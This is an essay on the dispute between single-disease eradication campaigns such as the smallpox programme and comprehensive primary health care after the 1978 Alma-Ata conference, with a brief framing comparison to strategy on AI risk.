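# Single-disease eradication campaigns versus primary health care after Alma-Ata, and what the dispute implies for AI risk strategy

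## Smallpox eradication, the Alma-Ata conference and the terms of the dispute

Governments and aid agencies that want to improve health in poor countries can mount a campaign against one disease, with its own staff, budget and end date, or they can build permanent services that deal with whatever illness people bring to them. In the 1970s the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, pursued both approaches. Health workers found the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977. In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, and adopted primary health care, a programme of basic care for everyone, as the way to reach "health for all" by 2000.

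Officials, doctors and historians have disagreed ever since about whether campaigns like the one against smallpox drain general health services or help build them. People who work on AI risk face a similar choice between targeting one specific danger and strengthening the institutions and defences that protect against many.

### The smallpox programme, 1958–1980

Smallpox is a viral disease that passes only from person to person, and doctors had had a vaccine against it since Edward Jenner's work of 1796. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, presented the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, with a plan to eradicate it worldwide. Part of his argument, according to Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues (1988) in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, was that countries without smallpox still spent large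 sums on vaccination because travellers could bring the disease back. That expense would end only when smallpox had ended everywhere. The Assembly asked WHO's director-general for a study and voted unanimously for global eradication in May 1959, though some accounts date the programme from Zhdanov's proposal the year before.

The 1959 plan relied on mass vaccination. WHO's planners believed that smallpox would die out in an area if 80 per cent of the population were successfully vaccinated within four to five years. About 977 million people lived where the disease was endemic (constantly present), and vaccinating them at ten US cents each would cost about $97.7 million. The 1960 budget for smallpox programmes was about $190,000, and no delegate commented on the gap.

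Accounts of the next seven years conflict. In Henderson and Klepac's *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013), D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later led the programme, recalled little progress. Bhattacharya and Campani's *Re-assessing the Foundations* (2020) argues instead that organised efforts in Asia and Latin America made real gains in these years, that the gains kept governments committed, and that participants' memoirs and WHO's official history, which Henderson co-wrote, overlook them. A 1965 report partly supports this argument, since in it the director-general credited twelve countries with ending smallpox since 1959. Governments reported about 61,000 cases in 1960 and just under 50,000 in 1964, but WHO's own staff put little trust in such figures, so they don't settle the disagreement.

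In 1966 Marcolino Candau, then WHO's director-general, asked the World Health Assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox on top of the regular budget, so that governments would have to show whether they meant the resolutions they had passed. The Assembly normally decided by acclamation, but it argued over this proposal for three days and approved it with 60 votes, two more than the 58 required.

The Intensified Programme began in 1967 under Henderson, who had come to Geneva from the US Centers for Disease Control. He and his fellow planners had added a second method, surveillance and containment, to mass vaccination. Clinics and hospitals reported their number of smallpox cases every week, even if it was zero. A small team went to each outbreak, vaccinated the people around it and searched for further cases. The number of endemic countries fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last natural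 case occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. After a two-year search for hidden outbreaks, an international commission confirmed in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and the Assembly declared it eradicated in May 1980.

### Halfdan Mahler and the Alma-Ata conference

Halfdan Mahler, a Danish doctor, succeeded Candau as director-general in 1973 and stayed until 1988, so he led WHO during both the end of smallpox and the Alma-Ata conference. In *The Origins of Primary Health Care and Selective Primary Health Care*, the historian Marcos Cueto (2004) describes him as charismatic, the son of a Baptist preacher, for whom "social justice" was a "holy word". A tuberculosis specialist, Mahler had directed a Red Cross campaign against the disease in Ecuador and then worked for WHO in India for most of the 1950s. According to *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, he had extensive experience of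 integrating tuberculosis control into basic health systems.

WHO had begun to turn towards general health services before Mahler's election. By Cueto's figures, its projects for developing basic health services rose from 85 in 1965 to 156 in 1971. Some of the ideas came from outside WHO. Visitors to China reported on the "barefoot doctors", villagers with a short medical training who looked after their own communities, and Christian medical missionaries had come to doubt whether the hospitals they had helped to set up were what poor countries needed.

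In 1976 Mahler proposed the target of "Health for All by the Year 2000". *The Third Ten Years of the World Health Organization* (Litsios, 2008) explains it as a level of health that would let everyone lead a socially and economically productive life. In a Bulletin of the World Health Organization interview, *Primary health care comes full circle* (2008), Mahler said that he and his colleagues wanted an acceptable level of health, shared fairly across the world, and had known they could not end all disease by 2000.

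The conference ran from 6 to 12 September 1978 and drew some 3,000 delegates. The Soviet government had offered $2 million towards it on condition that it took place in the Soviet Union. China, whose delegation had first suggested such a meeting, stayed away because of its quarrel with Moscow. The delegates approved the Declaration of Alma-Ata by acclamation. Its model of health care covered water, food, housing and community participation as well as clinical services. The World Health Assembly endorsed the declaration in 1979, the year the smallpox commission finished its work.

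### Why the two projects competed

Both projects depended on the same organisation's funds and on the same member governments. In the 1960s WHO was already spending a fifth or more of its money on a failing malaria eradication campaign, which left less for other work, and a second eradication campaign also needed money. In the same decade, Mahler recalled, member states began telling WHO that it had failed to support them with their health services, while many leading figures in its secretariat were specialists in communicable disease.

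The two camps also judged success differently. The smallpox planners of 1966 would count their programme a failure until cases reached zero, whatever share of the population it had vaccinated. Primary health care aimed for an acceptable and fairly shared level of health, which no single count could measure. A director-general reporting results to governments therefore had one programme with a numerical target and an end date, and another whose results would emerge slowly and in many places at once.

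Anne-Emanuelle Birn, in *Small(pox) success?* (2011), writes that smallpox eradication and primary health care became competing paradigms inside WHO, with Henderson and Mahler as their icons. Mahler warned in 1980 against choosing other diseases for eradication, and the two camps exchanged sharp words. In May 2010 both men, long retired from WHO, came to its Geneva headquarters to inaugurate a statue honouring the smallpox campaign.

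The division between eradication campaigns and primary health care was less clear than it can look in retrospect. Litsios treats smallpox eradication as a dramatic success for "appropriate technology", the simple and affordable tools that supporters of primary health care wanted. Bhattacharya and Campani object to histories that present malaria eradication, smallpox eradication and primary health care as a series of self-contained episodes, because the work on them overlapped.

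### Vertical and horizontal approaches

The terms of the dispute predate the conference. In 1965 WHO published *Mass campaigns and general health services*, a paper by C. L. Gonzalez that became a standard statement on how to organise health care. The health economist Anne Mills quotes its definitions in *Mass campaigns versus general health services* (2005). Under the horizontal approach, a government tackles health problems "on a wide front and on a long-term basis" through permanent institutions, the general health services. Under the vertical approach, it attacks one problem "by means of single-purpose machinery". Mills explains that a programme is vertical when a specialised service directs, supervises and carries out the work, wholly or mostly with its own dedicated health workers.

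In a hypothetical village, a nurse works at the health post all year. She treats fevers and wounds, sees pregnant women, vaccinates infants on set days and sends the seriously ill to the district hospital. The district health office pays her, supervises her and supplies her drugs. One morning a vaccination team arrives with its own vaccine and a single task. It answers to a campaign office in the capital. Henderson said that a vaccinator in the smallpox programme needed no more than 15 minutes of training with the new forked needle and could readily vaccinate 500 people a day. By evening the team may have protected the whole village against one disease, much faster than the nurse could have done alone. The next morning the team is in another village, while the nurse is still at the health post to treat a child with a fever.

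The health post is an example of the horizontal approach, and the team is an example of the vertical one. If the campaign has set up its own staff, supervision and supply lines alongside the government's, public health writers call these parallel structures. In the village, the team may borrow the nurse for the day, and may leave behind a refrigerator or a list of every child under five that she can use afterwards.

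In Mills's summary, Gonzalez held that governments should coordinate campaigns and general health services and combine them in various ways, with a single scheme of general services as the long-term goal. He thought general services had the advantage of being comprehensive, permanent and able to adjust as disease patterns changed, while campaigns could deal with a disease so widespread that it held back a whole country's development. Whether a campaign suited a particular disease depended on how much the disease mattered, what the population wanted, which tools existed and whether the administration could manage the work. He also proposed retraining single-purpose campaign workers as multipurpose workers who could form the core of a basic health service.

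Gonzalez's position already had a long history. WHO's director-general had written in his report for 1951 that many eradication campaigns would have only temporary effects unless permanent health services followed them. Fendall, Southgate and Berrie (1963), in *Trypanosomiasis control in relation to other public health services*, argued instead that rural Africa needed a broad general health service before anyone began campaigns against sleeping sickness or any other disease.

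Countries were slow to combine the two approaches. Nepal, one of Mills's examples, began to fold malaria control and other vertical programmes into its general services in six districts in 1974, but did so on a large scale only in 1988. Mills thought that Gonzalez would have been dismayed by how little low-income countries had strengthened their health services in the forty years after he wrote. She was as critical of the research. A comprehensive review in 2001 had found many opinion pieces but very few empirical studies comparing the two approaches, and most of those studies were of poor quality.

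### Eradication, elimination, control and the vaccination terms

Three words for what a programme can achieve against a disease are easy to confuse, and older writers used them loosely.

Control means keeping a disease at an acceptable level by continuing effort. People still catch it, and if the effort stops, it spreads again.

Elimination means new infections have fallen to zero in one region. The disease survives elsewhere, so the region has to maintain its control measures. The Soviet Union stopped the transmission of smallpox on its territory in 1936, yet it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers brought the disease in from Afghanistan and Iran.

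Eradication means the permanent, worldwide reduction of new infections to zero, after which control measures can stop. By this definition, a country cannot eradicate a disease by itself. Usage in the sources varies. Fenner and colleagues accept "area eradication" for a success confined to a large, well-defined region, which is elimination in this report's terms.

In routine immunization, permanent health services give each child a set of vaccines on a schedule. A mass vaccination campaign, known in the technical literature as a "supplementary immunization activity", is a short drive to vaccinate everyone in an age group, whatever vaccines they have had before. A country can use both for the same disease.

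Researchers usually judge how well routine immunization is working by DTP3 coverage, the share of children who have received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The doses are given weeks apart, so coverage reflects whether a health service can reach the same child three times. A polio or measles campaign does not raise DTP3 coverage directly, because its teams bring a different vaccine. DTP3 coverage is therefore a useful indicator of what happens to routine services during a campaign.

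### The positions and the four questions between them

Four positions recur in the dispute. Advocates of eradication want concentrated campaigns, one disease at a time, against the few diseases that can be eradicated. Advocates of comprehensive primary health care support the Alma-Ata model of basic care for all, with community participation and action on the causes of ill health. The other two positions are compromises. Selective primary health care, which Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren proposed in 1979 as an interim strategy, provides a short list of cheap and effective interventions that planners choose by disease burden and feasibility. The diagonal approach accepts money and goals tied to a single disease and deliberately uses them to strengthen general health services.

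Some of what divides these camps is a matter of values, such as how much weight to give to fairness or to local choice. Much of it, however, turns on four questions of fact:

1. Do campaigns weaken routine health services while they run, for example by taking nurses away from their clinics?
2. Do the staff, laboratories and reporting systems that a campaign builds go on working after it ends?
3. Did health improve where governments tried comprehensive primary health care, and did the services last?
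4. When is it worth paying to go from control of a disease all the way to eradication?

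## The case for eradicating one disease at a time

Most health services aim to bring a disease down to an acceptable level, but advocates of eradication object to that aim. Fred Soper, an American physician who took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's yellow fever work in Brazil in 1930, objected bluntly. In *Rehabilitation of the Eradication Concept in Prevention of Communicable Diseases* (1965), he complained that his profession had made "a modicum of preventable disease" respectable. He thought that once doctors knew how to prevent a disease, they could no longer defend tolerating some of it.

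### Soper's campaigns against mosquitoes

Soper's confidence came from an unplanned success. In cities, yellow fever is carried by the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which breeds in household water containers. Inspectors searched houses for larvae, usually aiming to get the share of infested houses below 5 per cent. But yellow fever kept coming back. In 1929 it reappeared in the city of Recife after five years of uninterrupted work, and investigators found far more mosquitoes there than the inspectors had reported.

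Soper spent some weeks on the inspectors' rounds, climbing roofs and filling in forms with them. He decided that everything depended on whether the inspector did the job. His service mapped each city into zones, made one person responsible for each zone and put a register in every house. Inspectors earned a bonus only in months when a supervisor had checked enough of their work. When an arsenal near Rio de Janeiro blew up one morning and killed everyone inside, the service dismissed the inspector who was scheduled to be there, because his survival showed that he had skipped the visit.

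By 1933 the mosquito had vanished from many of Brazil's north-eastern coastal cities. Soper called this "a free ride", and argued from it that zero is in general easier to check than a low level, because a single mosquito disproves a claim of zero, while telling 3 per cent from 6 per cent requires another count. Widening the cleared area also cost less than defending its edge. The service cleared the suburbs to protect the cities, then moved into the interior, and in 1947 Brazil persuaded the governments of the Americas to try to clear the mosquito from the whole hemisphere.

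Soper learned the danger of delay from his experience with another mosquito, *Anopheles gambiae*, Africa's most effective carrier of malaria. When it was found in the Brazilian port of Natal in 1930, it occupied only a few square miles, but Soper failed to interest either the health authorities or the Rockefeller Foundation in getting rid of it. After it caused catastrophic epidemics in 1938, a campaign removed it from Brazil in less than two years.

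Soper called these successes eradication, although they covered single countries or regions. By 1946, Brazil was being reinfested from neighbouring countries. Staff who collected liver samples from people who had died of fevers discovered that the yellow fever virus also lived in forest animals, and Soper admitted that eradicating the disease itself had never been possible.

### What a target of zero changes

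Smallpox gave the eradicationists better evidence. Before 1967, governments measured progress by counting vaccinations. Several reported vaccinating half or more of their people every year while smallpox remained common. *Lessons and Benefits*, the final chapter of the official history that Fenner, Henderson and their colleagues published in 1988, says these governments ignored a plain sign of poor vaccine or poor supervision. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* recounts that Indian vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren many times, and missed the children who were not at school.

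In 1967, the smallpox programme's target became zero cases. Managers then needed to know where the outbreaks were, so they had to repair case reporting. In *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme*, Henderson (1987) named setting measurable objectives and evaluating progress against them as the programme's most important lesson.

A target of zero also changes whom a service has to reach. Clinics treat the people who come to them, and Fenner and colleagues wrote that in poor countries these were usually the better educated. An eradication programme must also reach people who never visit a clinic, because a chain of infection among them can restart an epidemic. In India, smallpox staff searched villages and eventually houses, and paid begging families with smallpox small sums to stay in isolation. Fenner and colleagues also found it far simpler to supervise 10 to 25 special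 vaccination teams than 100 to 250 health centres.

*Lessons and Benefits* also defends a separate budget. Politicians prefer to pay for hospitals, which voters can see. The doctors who advise them are mostly clinicians, and the people who most need preventive work have the least influence. A time-limited campaign against one disease can attract money that would otherwise go to curative care. It also suits donors, whose interest in smallpox was hard to hold for much more than five or six years.

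The claim that an eradication goal attracts money is the weakest part of this case. Henderson reported in *Eradication* (1998) that cash donations to WHO for smallpox totalled only $79,500 from 1967 to 1973, though some countries gave vaccine and the United States paid for a separate programme in West Africa. Large contributions began only in 1974. Henderson himself came to doubt the argument. In his interview with Klepac, he called the belief that governments will pay for disease control only if the goal is eradication "a weak excuse" for failing to educate and persuade them.

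### How surveillance and containment worked

The method that ended smallpox emerged early in the programme. While investigating outbreaks in eastern Nigeria, William Foege, an American doctor, and local staff discovered that the disease was much less contagious than many people believed. Henderson recalled in the medical news outlet Healio (2013) that limited measures around each outbreak could stop it quickly.

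The course of the illness explains why. An infected person stayed well, and could not infect others, for up to 17 days. Fever followed, and then the rash. By the time patients became infectious they were usually ill enough to stay in bed, so most of them passed the virus to few people. A team that arrived soon after the rash appeared could therefore get ahead of the next round of infections. It worked in this order:

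1. Find the cases. Where clinics were scarce or their weekly reports came late, staff went looking. In Indonesia a worker would show schoolchildren a picture of a child with the rash and ask which houses had smallpox. In India 130,000 health workers searched whole states in ten-day sweeps, aiming to cover 90 per cent of houses every two months.
2. Isolate the patients, at home or in a separate building, until they could no longer infect anyone.
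3. Vaccinate the patients' contacts and everyone living nearby, whether or not they had had the vaccine before (in South Asia, sometimes against their will).
4. Repeat the process around every further case found nearby.
5. Check the results and correct the work. Supervisors and field staff from different areas met every two weeks or every month to compare figures, and managers moved people and supplies to wherever the disease was spreading.

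From 1974 the programme set standards for these steps. Staff had to discover 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first patient falling ill and begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. No new case was to appear more than 17 days after containment began. An infected person could remain well for at most 17 days, so a later case meant the team had missed somebody.

Early searches in India found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had been reporting none. Henderson dated the country's last case to little more than 18 months after the first search. Progress had been even faster in western and central Africa, where 17 of the 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years of the programme's start, although they included some of the poorest and most heavily infected in the world.

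### Vaccine or management?

Some people in the smallpox campaign concluded that surveillance and containment worked so well that mass vaccination should stop. Henderson disagreed. Many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967, and Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi did so before they could establish containment programmes. In his view, a potent, heat-stable vaccine mattered even more than containment.

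Getting such a vaccine was largely a matter of management. In the 1950s a British scientist had worked out how to freeze-dry smallpox vaccine on a commercial scale, yet Henderson estimated that at least 80 per cent of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. WHO arranged for Dutch and Canadian laboratories to test the vaccine, and consultants wrote a production manual and advised manufacturers in poorer countries. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard. The introduction to Henderson's article *Smallpox Eradication*, from the time of WHO's announcement, credits the success to old epidemiological techniques and the marshalling of forces around the world rather than to any magical new weapon.

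Research also changed how teams worked, although senior WHO officials opposed it because they thought better administration would be enough. Field studies showed that vaccination protected people for far longer than textbooks stated, so teams could worry less about revaccinating those who already had a scar.

These accounts come mostly from people who ran the programme. Bhattacharya and Campani criticise histories in which a few Americans develop the decisive ideas in West Africa and take them to other countries, while Asian and African health workers are mentioned only briefly. They also regard the official history as partly a diplomatic document that plays down the variety of local experiments. Their criticism doesn't undermine the claim that the method worked, but it makes it harder to say how much credit central leadership deserves.

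### The conditions of eradicability

Fenner and colleagues warned readers not to treat smallpox as a template. They listed the features that had made it unusually easy to eradicate:

- The virus had no animal host, so it could not return from wildlife.
- Cases were visible. The rash was easy to recognise, and people infected without symptoms did not pass the virus on.
- Nobody carried the virus for long periods, and one attack gave lifelong immunity.
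- A single dose of a cheap vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and the vaccine could travel without refrigeration.
- People feared smallpox everywhere, so health authorities in rich and poor countries alike had a reason to act.

Yellow fever, rabies and plague are ruled out as candidates for eradication because they have animal hosts. Tuberculosis and leprosy are ruled out because their bacteria can lie dormant in a person for decades. Smallpox had no animal host, an advantage it shares with measles and polio. It also had visible cases and a heat-stable, single-dose vaccine, which are much rarer advantages that polio lacks.

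| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Animal host | None | None |
| Visible cases | Distinctive rash | Paralysis in one infected person among 1,000 or more |
| Confirming a case | By sight | Laboratory test |
| Silent spread | No | Yes, over large areas |
| Vaccine doses needed | One | At least three (oral vaccine) |
| Vaccine and heat | Stable for over a month at 37°C | Needs refrigeration almost until use |

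Measles has some of these traits, yet the method fails against it. A single dose of vaccine protects 90 to 95 per cent of children. But the virus spreads so fast that more than 90 per cent of the population must be immune to stop it, and teams that respond to outbreaks arrive too late. Fenner and colleagues thought that no other human disease had all the traits that made smallpox suitable for eradication.

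Conditions that favour eradication can also disappear. Smallpox vaccine is dangerous for people with weakened immune systems, and the campaign finished shortly before the AIDS epidemic began. The New York Times reported the argument that a few years' delay might have made eradication impossible. Eradicationists see this as a reason to move quickly against any disease that can be eradicated.

### Henderson's criticism of primary health care

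After 1978, supporters of primary health care attacked the smallpox programme as authoritarian and out of date. Henderson replied that they had no adequate way of knowing whether their own programmes worked, and he described basic health services as "less explicitly defined" than campaigns against a disease.

*Lessons and Benefits* makes a more specific criticism. It accepts Alma-Ata's aim of providing more than curative care, but objects to discussing primary health care as if every part of it needed the same kind of organisation. Conventionally trained doctors who run a clinic tend to judge it by its staff's skills, its equipment and the number of patients it treats. The people running an immunization programme have to judge it by how much disease remains in the whole community, including among people who never visit the clinic. The paper reports from experience that few health systems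 could do both jobs, and that curative medicine usually took priority.

Henderson also wanted public health to include more than eradication campaigns. He hoped that programmes against tuberculosis, leprosy and vitamin A deficiency would adopt measurable goals and surveillance, and that the people running them would stop assuming that every vaccine or drug must come from a primary health centre. His argument for goals and surveillance also applies when a government aims only to control a disease, since it can still count cases and correct its methods. But the argument suits some kinds of health work better than others. A manager can learn little from infection counts about whether a nurse treats wounds well or whether villagers have any say in how their clinic runs.

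### The malaria eradication programme

The main objection to the eradicationists is that their campaign against malaria failed. In 1955 the World Health Assembly committed WHO to eradicating the disease. Workers sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes that rested there. If spraying interrupted transmission for long enough, infections would die out and the spraying could end. Mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to insecticide, and in 1954 governments in the Americas had declared eradication an emergency need.

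The malaria programme was strictly vertical. Its planners required the director in each country to report to the head of government, outside the health ministry, and to run an independent service with its own staff and pay scales. A standard manual set identical job descriptions for every country and prescribed the charts for each office wall. The planners suspended research because they believed they already had the necessary tools. Henderson put the programme's share of WHO's total spending over 15 years at more than a third, though elsewhere he said a fifth or more. The United States contributed nearly $1 billion.

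The campaign was global in name only, since it operated in Latin America and South Asia but Ethiopia is the only African country that Henderson names. Soper knew that Africa was difficult because its mosquitoes were exceptionally efficient carriers, trained staff were few, transport was poor and governments had little money. He still saw "no insuperable obstacles". He was wrong, and without Africa the campaign could not have eradicated the disease even if it had succeeded everywhere else.

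In 1969, WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria. The disease returned in force to India and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where it had almost disappeared. The campaign's failure also discouraged support for eradicating other diseases. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had helped the malaria campaign but refused to contribute to the smallpox campaign, and several other agencies adopted policies against funding another eradication effort. Henderson conceded that the malaria service had also hurt general health services, because its higher pay attracted some of their best people.

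He replied that the failure discredited the programme's design. Its planners had never tested their strategy in large pilot projects in the hardest areas, and he believed such tests would have stopped the campaign before it started. The smallpox programme took nearly the opposite approach. Its small budget could not pay for a separate service, so it worked through existing health staff, set broad goals, let each country choose its own methods and encouraged research.

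This is a good defence of the smallpox programme, but it weakens the general case for eradication. The malaria programme's manual closely resembled the one Soper's service had used in Brazil, with detailed job descriptions and constant checking. Soper considered meticulous administration the secret of his success, while Henderson blamed this rigid approach for the malaria programme's failure. Both men believed that management decides the outcome, but they recommended different kinds. Malaria also lacked most of the traits that had made smallpox easier to eradicate, so a more flexible programme might have failed as well.

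Some advocates of eradication argue that even a failed campaign leaves a disease under better control. Fenner and colleagues rejected this, pointing to the credibility and funding lost after the malaria eradication campaign failed.

### Henderson's doubts about further campaigns

Soper remained a convinced eradicationist until his death in 1977, as the historian Nancy Stepan notes in an essay for the website Rorotoko (2012). Henderson, who succeeded where Soper's malaria campaign had failed, spent most of the next three decades arguing against further eradication campaigns. In 1980 he and Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, gave the opening talks at a meeting in the United States on which disease to eradicate next. Others there proposed leprosy, urban rabies and gum disease. Henderson and Fenner said that no suitable candidate existed, and organisers of later meetings on the subject did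 not invite them back.

Henderson's reasons came from the smallpox campaign, which he thought had succeeded by the narrowest of margins. Wars, floods, refugees and obstructive officials could each have stopped it, and it was lucky more than once. He considered the World Health Assembly's 1988 decision to eradicate polio emotional, because it came without a plan or a budget. In *Lessons from the eradication campaigns* (Henderson, 1999), he warned that the polio managers' neglect of research could be a fatal error.

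In February 2011 Henderson changed his mind about polio eradication, shortly after the press had quoted him as a strong opponent. End the Neglect's *Global Health Giant Joins Fight to Eliminate Polio* (2011) welcomed the news. Ciro de Quadros, who had led the elimination of polio in the Americas and had worked under Henderson in Ethiopia, had persuaded him. The virus and the vaccine had not changed, but Henderson said that he had been "unaware of how committed Gates is", according to an article quoted in the blog post *Can Polio Be Eradicated?* (2013). Bill Gates had made polio his first priority, and Henderson had always counted sustained political and financial support among the conditions for success.

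In the interview published in 2013, he still found it difficult to picture a feasible and affordable way to end polio completely, because the live virus in the oral vaccine can mutate, spread and paralyse people. He wanted to see a thorough plan, an established research programme, success in a large demonstration area and firm commitment from most countries before any new eradication programme began. One of the seven eradication programmes launched by then had succeeded.

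## The case for comprehensive primary health care

In 1980, Henderson and Fenner told a meeting in the United States that no disease other than smallpox was a suitable candidate for eradication. Halfdan Mahler gave the World Health Assembly much the same advice that year. WHO could learn from the smallpox campaign, he wrote in his report for 1978–1979, but the idea of singling out further diseases for worldwide eradication was "tempting but illusory". His stated reason was that the epidemiology of smallpox was "unlike that of any other disease". Birn takes this to mean that the virus passed only from person to person. If that is what Mahler meant, his reason was too simple, because measles and polio have no animal host either.

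Birn thinks Mahler also had an unstated motive: he saw the celebration of smallpox eradication as a distraction from the Declaration of Alma-Ata, which he presented in the same report as likely to change the course of health work worldwide. If she is right, he would have objected even to a campaign that could succeed. He also disliked the idea of WHO giving orders. According to *Visualising Primary Health Care*, he told WHO's regional advisers in 1974 that it had "no right to impose on Governments".

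Birn suggests that Mahler's opposition may have delayed further eradication campaigns. The Assembly did not vote for another until May 1988, two months before he retired. Even then, his closest adviser, Joshua Cohen, wanted the resolution to use the word "elimination" rather than "eradication" for polio, but the Assembly was too keen to repeat the smallpox success.

### The text of the Declaration

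The Declaration has ten short articles. WHO's *Primary Health Care* (1978) includes them along with the conference's 22 recommendations and a longer report by WHO and UNICEF. The delegates used this report as their working paper, and it explains how the model was supposed to work.

Article VI defines primary health care as essential care that everyone in a community can reach, with their full participation and at a cost that they and their country can afford. Its methods have to be scientifically sound and acceptable to the people who use them. It is where people first meet the health system, and also that system's "central function and main focus". Hospitals would therefore exist largely to support it, by training and supervising its workers, sending supplies and treating the patients it could not. This would have reversed the usual pattern of spending. WHO and UNICEF complained that most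 health money went to sophisticated institutions in cities, while perhaps four-fifths of the world's people had no permanent health care at all. (The conference's own summary put the share without proper care at more than half, so these were rough estimates.)

Article VII lists what primary health care must include at the least:

- education about local health problems and how to prevent them
- food supply and proper nutrition
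- safe water and basic sanitation
- family planning and care for mothers and children
- immunization against the most important infections
- work against diseases that are constantly present in the area
- treatment for everyday illnesses and injuries
- essential drugs

The list includes immunization and disease control, so the delegates at Alma-Ata accepted the need to fight particular diseases. But they objected to using separate administrative structures to do it, and recommended that governments merge single-purpose programmes into primary health care "as quickly and smoothly as possible".

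Under Article IV of the Declaration of Alma-Ata, people have a right and a duty to take part in planning and carrying out their health care. WHO and UNICEF wanted villagers to assess their own problems, set priorities, and control the health workers and any money they had contributed. In many countries the workers would be local people with brief training, preferably chosen by the village. The two agencies left open the most contentious question, which was whether an elected village health committee should have full powers or only make proposals to somebody else.

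Self-reliance meant that a country and its communities could keep the service running themselves. Local people should be able to maintain the equipment, and local factories should make it where possible. A WHO committee had recently drawn up a model list of about 200 essential drugs, and a village would need fewer. Foreign money was welcome as long as it did not replace a government's own efforts.

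The delegates also wanted agriculture, education, housing, public works and other sectors to coordinate their work with the health services. This proposal went well beyond a health ministry's authority, and it assumed that people fall ill partly because of their living conditions.

### Many diseases with the same causes

WHO and UNICEF argued that poor people's illnesses share causes. A badly fed child catches infections more easily, and each infection leaves the child worse nourished. Clean water reduces sickness and death, especially among infants. A well-built house keeps out insects and rodents that carry disease. Economic development can also make people ill. Malaria mosquitoes can breed in irrigation canals, and artificial lakes can fill with the snails that carry schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. An agriculture ministry may therefore affect malaria as much as a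 health ministry does.

If this is right, a campaign against one disease leaves the causes of the others in place. The nurse in the hypothetical village may treat the same child for diarrhoea several times a year while the family keeps drinking from a dirty well. A second campaign, against another disease, has to pay again for vehicles, supervisors and the journey to the village. Birn asks her readers to imagine the waste if hundreds of such campaigns ran at once.

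The arguments about shared causes and repeated costs are independent. A new well prevents illness even if there is no clinic, and a clinic that offers ten services saves nine journeys even if nobody in the village becomes less poor.

WHO and UNICEF offered little data for either argument, and smallpox is an awkward case for the first, about shared causes. Some of the poorest countries in Africa got rid of smallpox within two years, while housing, water and incomes stayed the same. Vaccination broke the chain of infection even though the poverty that had helped the virus spread remained. Ending smallpox did nothing about diarrhoea, which many different germs cause, or malnutrition, which no vaccine can prevent, and the claim about shared causes is more convincing for both.

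### China, India, Latin America and the Soviet Union

Supporters of primary health care had working examples in mind. In 1975 WHO published *Health by the People*, ten country studies edited by Kenneth Newell, who directed WHO's work on strengthening health services. The book argued that village care often worked where people shared responsibility for it with the health services. Its stated purpose was to present successes for others to copy, so it can't show how often such projects failed.

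China was the best-known example. In 1965 Mao Zedong complained that the health ministry served only 15 per cent of the population and suggested renaming it the "Ministry of Urban Gentlemen's Health". *The development and reform of public health in China* reports that most barefoot doctors came from families with inherited medical knowledge or knew a little traditional medicine. Local governments appointed them but paid them no fixed salary, so they lived by farming. They worked in the villages, below township health centres and county institutions.

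According to Banerji (1999), in *A Fundamental Shift in the Approach to International Health*, India's government began building Primary Health Centres in 1952 to offer integrated services to whole rural populations. In the late 1970s it added community health workers chosen by local people, under the slogan "people's health in people's hands". Indian research on tuberculosis gave this approach unusually good support by showing that patients treated at home did as well as those in a sanatorium, and that many people with the disease were already seeking help at Primary Health Centres and other clinics. A general service could therefore find and treat them without a separate campaign.

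Banerji credits Mahler and the Indian tuberculosis specialist P. V. Benjamin with setting up the national programme based on this work. Former colleagues quoted in *Negotiating social medicine in a postcolonial context* traced much of Mahler's later thinking to his years in India. His experience there was almost the opposite of Henderson's, because the smallpox programme had to find every case, including people who never visited a clinic, while a tuberculosis programme could do a great deal of good by treating the people who came to clinics.

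Latin America provided further examples. *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries* names community health programmes in Tanzania, Yugoslavia and rural Venezuela, and adds that health planners studied Cuba.

The Soviet Union could point to its own tradition of feldshers, health workers with less training than doctors who often served in the countryside. It was also competing with China. In *Alma-Ata Revisited*, published in Perspectives in Health, the WHO official David Tejada de Rivero recalls that Dimitri Venediktov, a Soviet deputy health minister, came to his home in Geneva in January 1976 and offered $2 million. Venediktov explained that the leading socialist power could not allow China a victory in the Third World. Tejada de Rivero remembered the conference as a new idea then, but Fleck reports that member states had already called one "desirable" in May 1975.

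The health minister of the Soviet Union, Boris Petrovsky, presided over the conference, and halfway through, the hosts took delegates to see feldsher posts and hospitals in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. But Soviet and Kazakh archives suggest that the authorities did not at first want to host a conference. Afterwards, according to the University of Exeter, they kept some distance from Health for All and went back to promoting the Soviet health system through direct ties with individual countries.

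Neither communist power was a good example of Article IV. Banerji, who admired the barefoot doctors, observed that the socialist countries, including China, lacked democratic control of community health services.

### Birn's criticisms of eradication

Thirty years after the end of smallpox, Birn listed the complaints against eradication. Several are empirical claims about what campaigns do. She argues that global targets push aside local needs, that campaigns may bypass national and local authorities and leave health infrastructure to deteriorate, and that coercion can make people distrust other public health work.

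Her clearest example of missed chances to treat other illness comes from the 1910s and 1920s, before WHO existed, when the Rockefeller Foundation ran campaigns in many countries against hookworm, an intestinal parasite. Its officers had to ignore other conditions, often far more serious, to meet their treatment targets. As evidence of the burden on poor countries, she notes that the low-income countries where smallpox was endemic paid about two-thirds of the cost of the campaign against it. She adds that calculations of the smallpox campaign's value leave out the housing, nutrition and sanitation that WHO and these governments might have bought with the money.

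The two-thirds figure shows who paid but not what they gave up. Birn cites other writers on the decline of infrastructure and routine care and gives no measurements. A campaign that ignored other illnesses did not necessarily make their treatment worse than it would have been without the campaign. Showing that it did would require comparing places or periods with and without a campaign.

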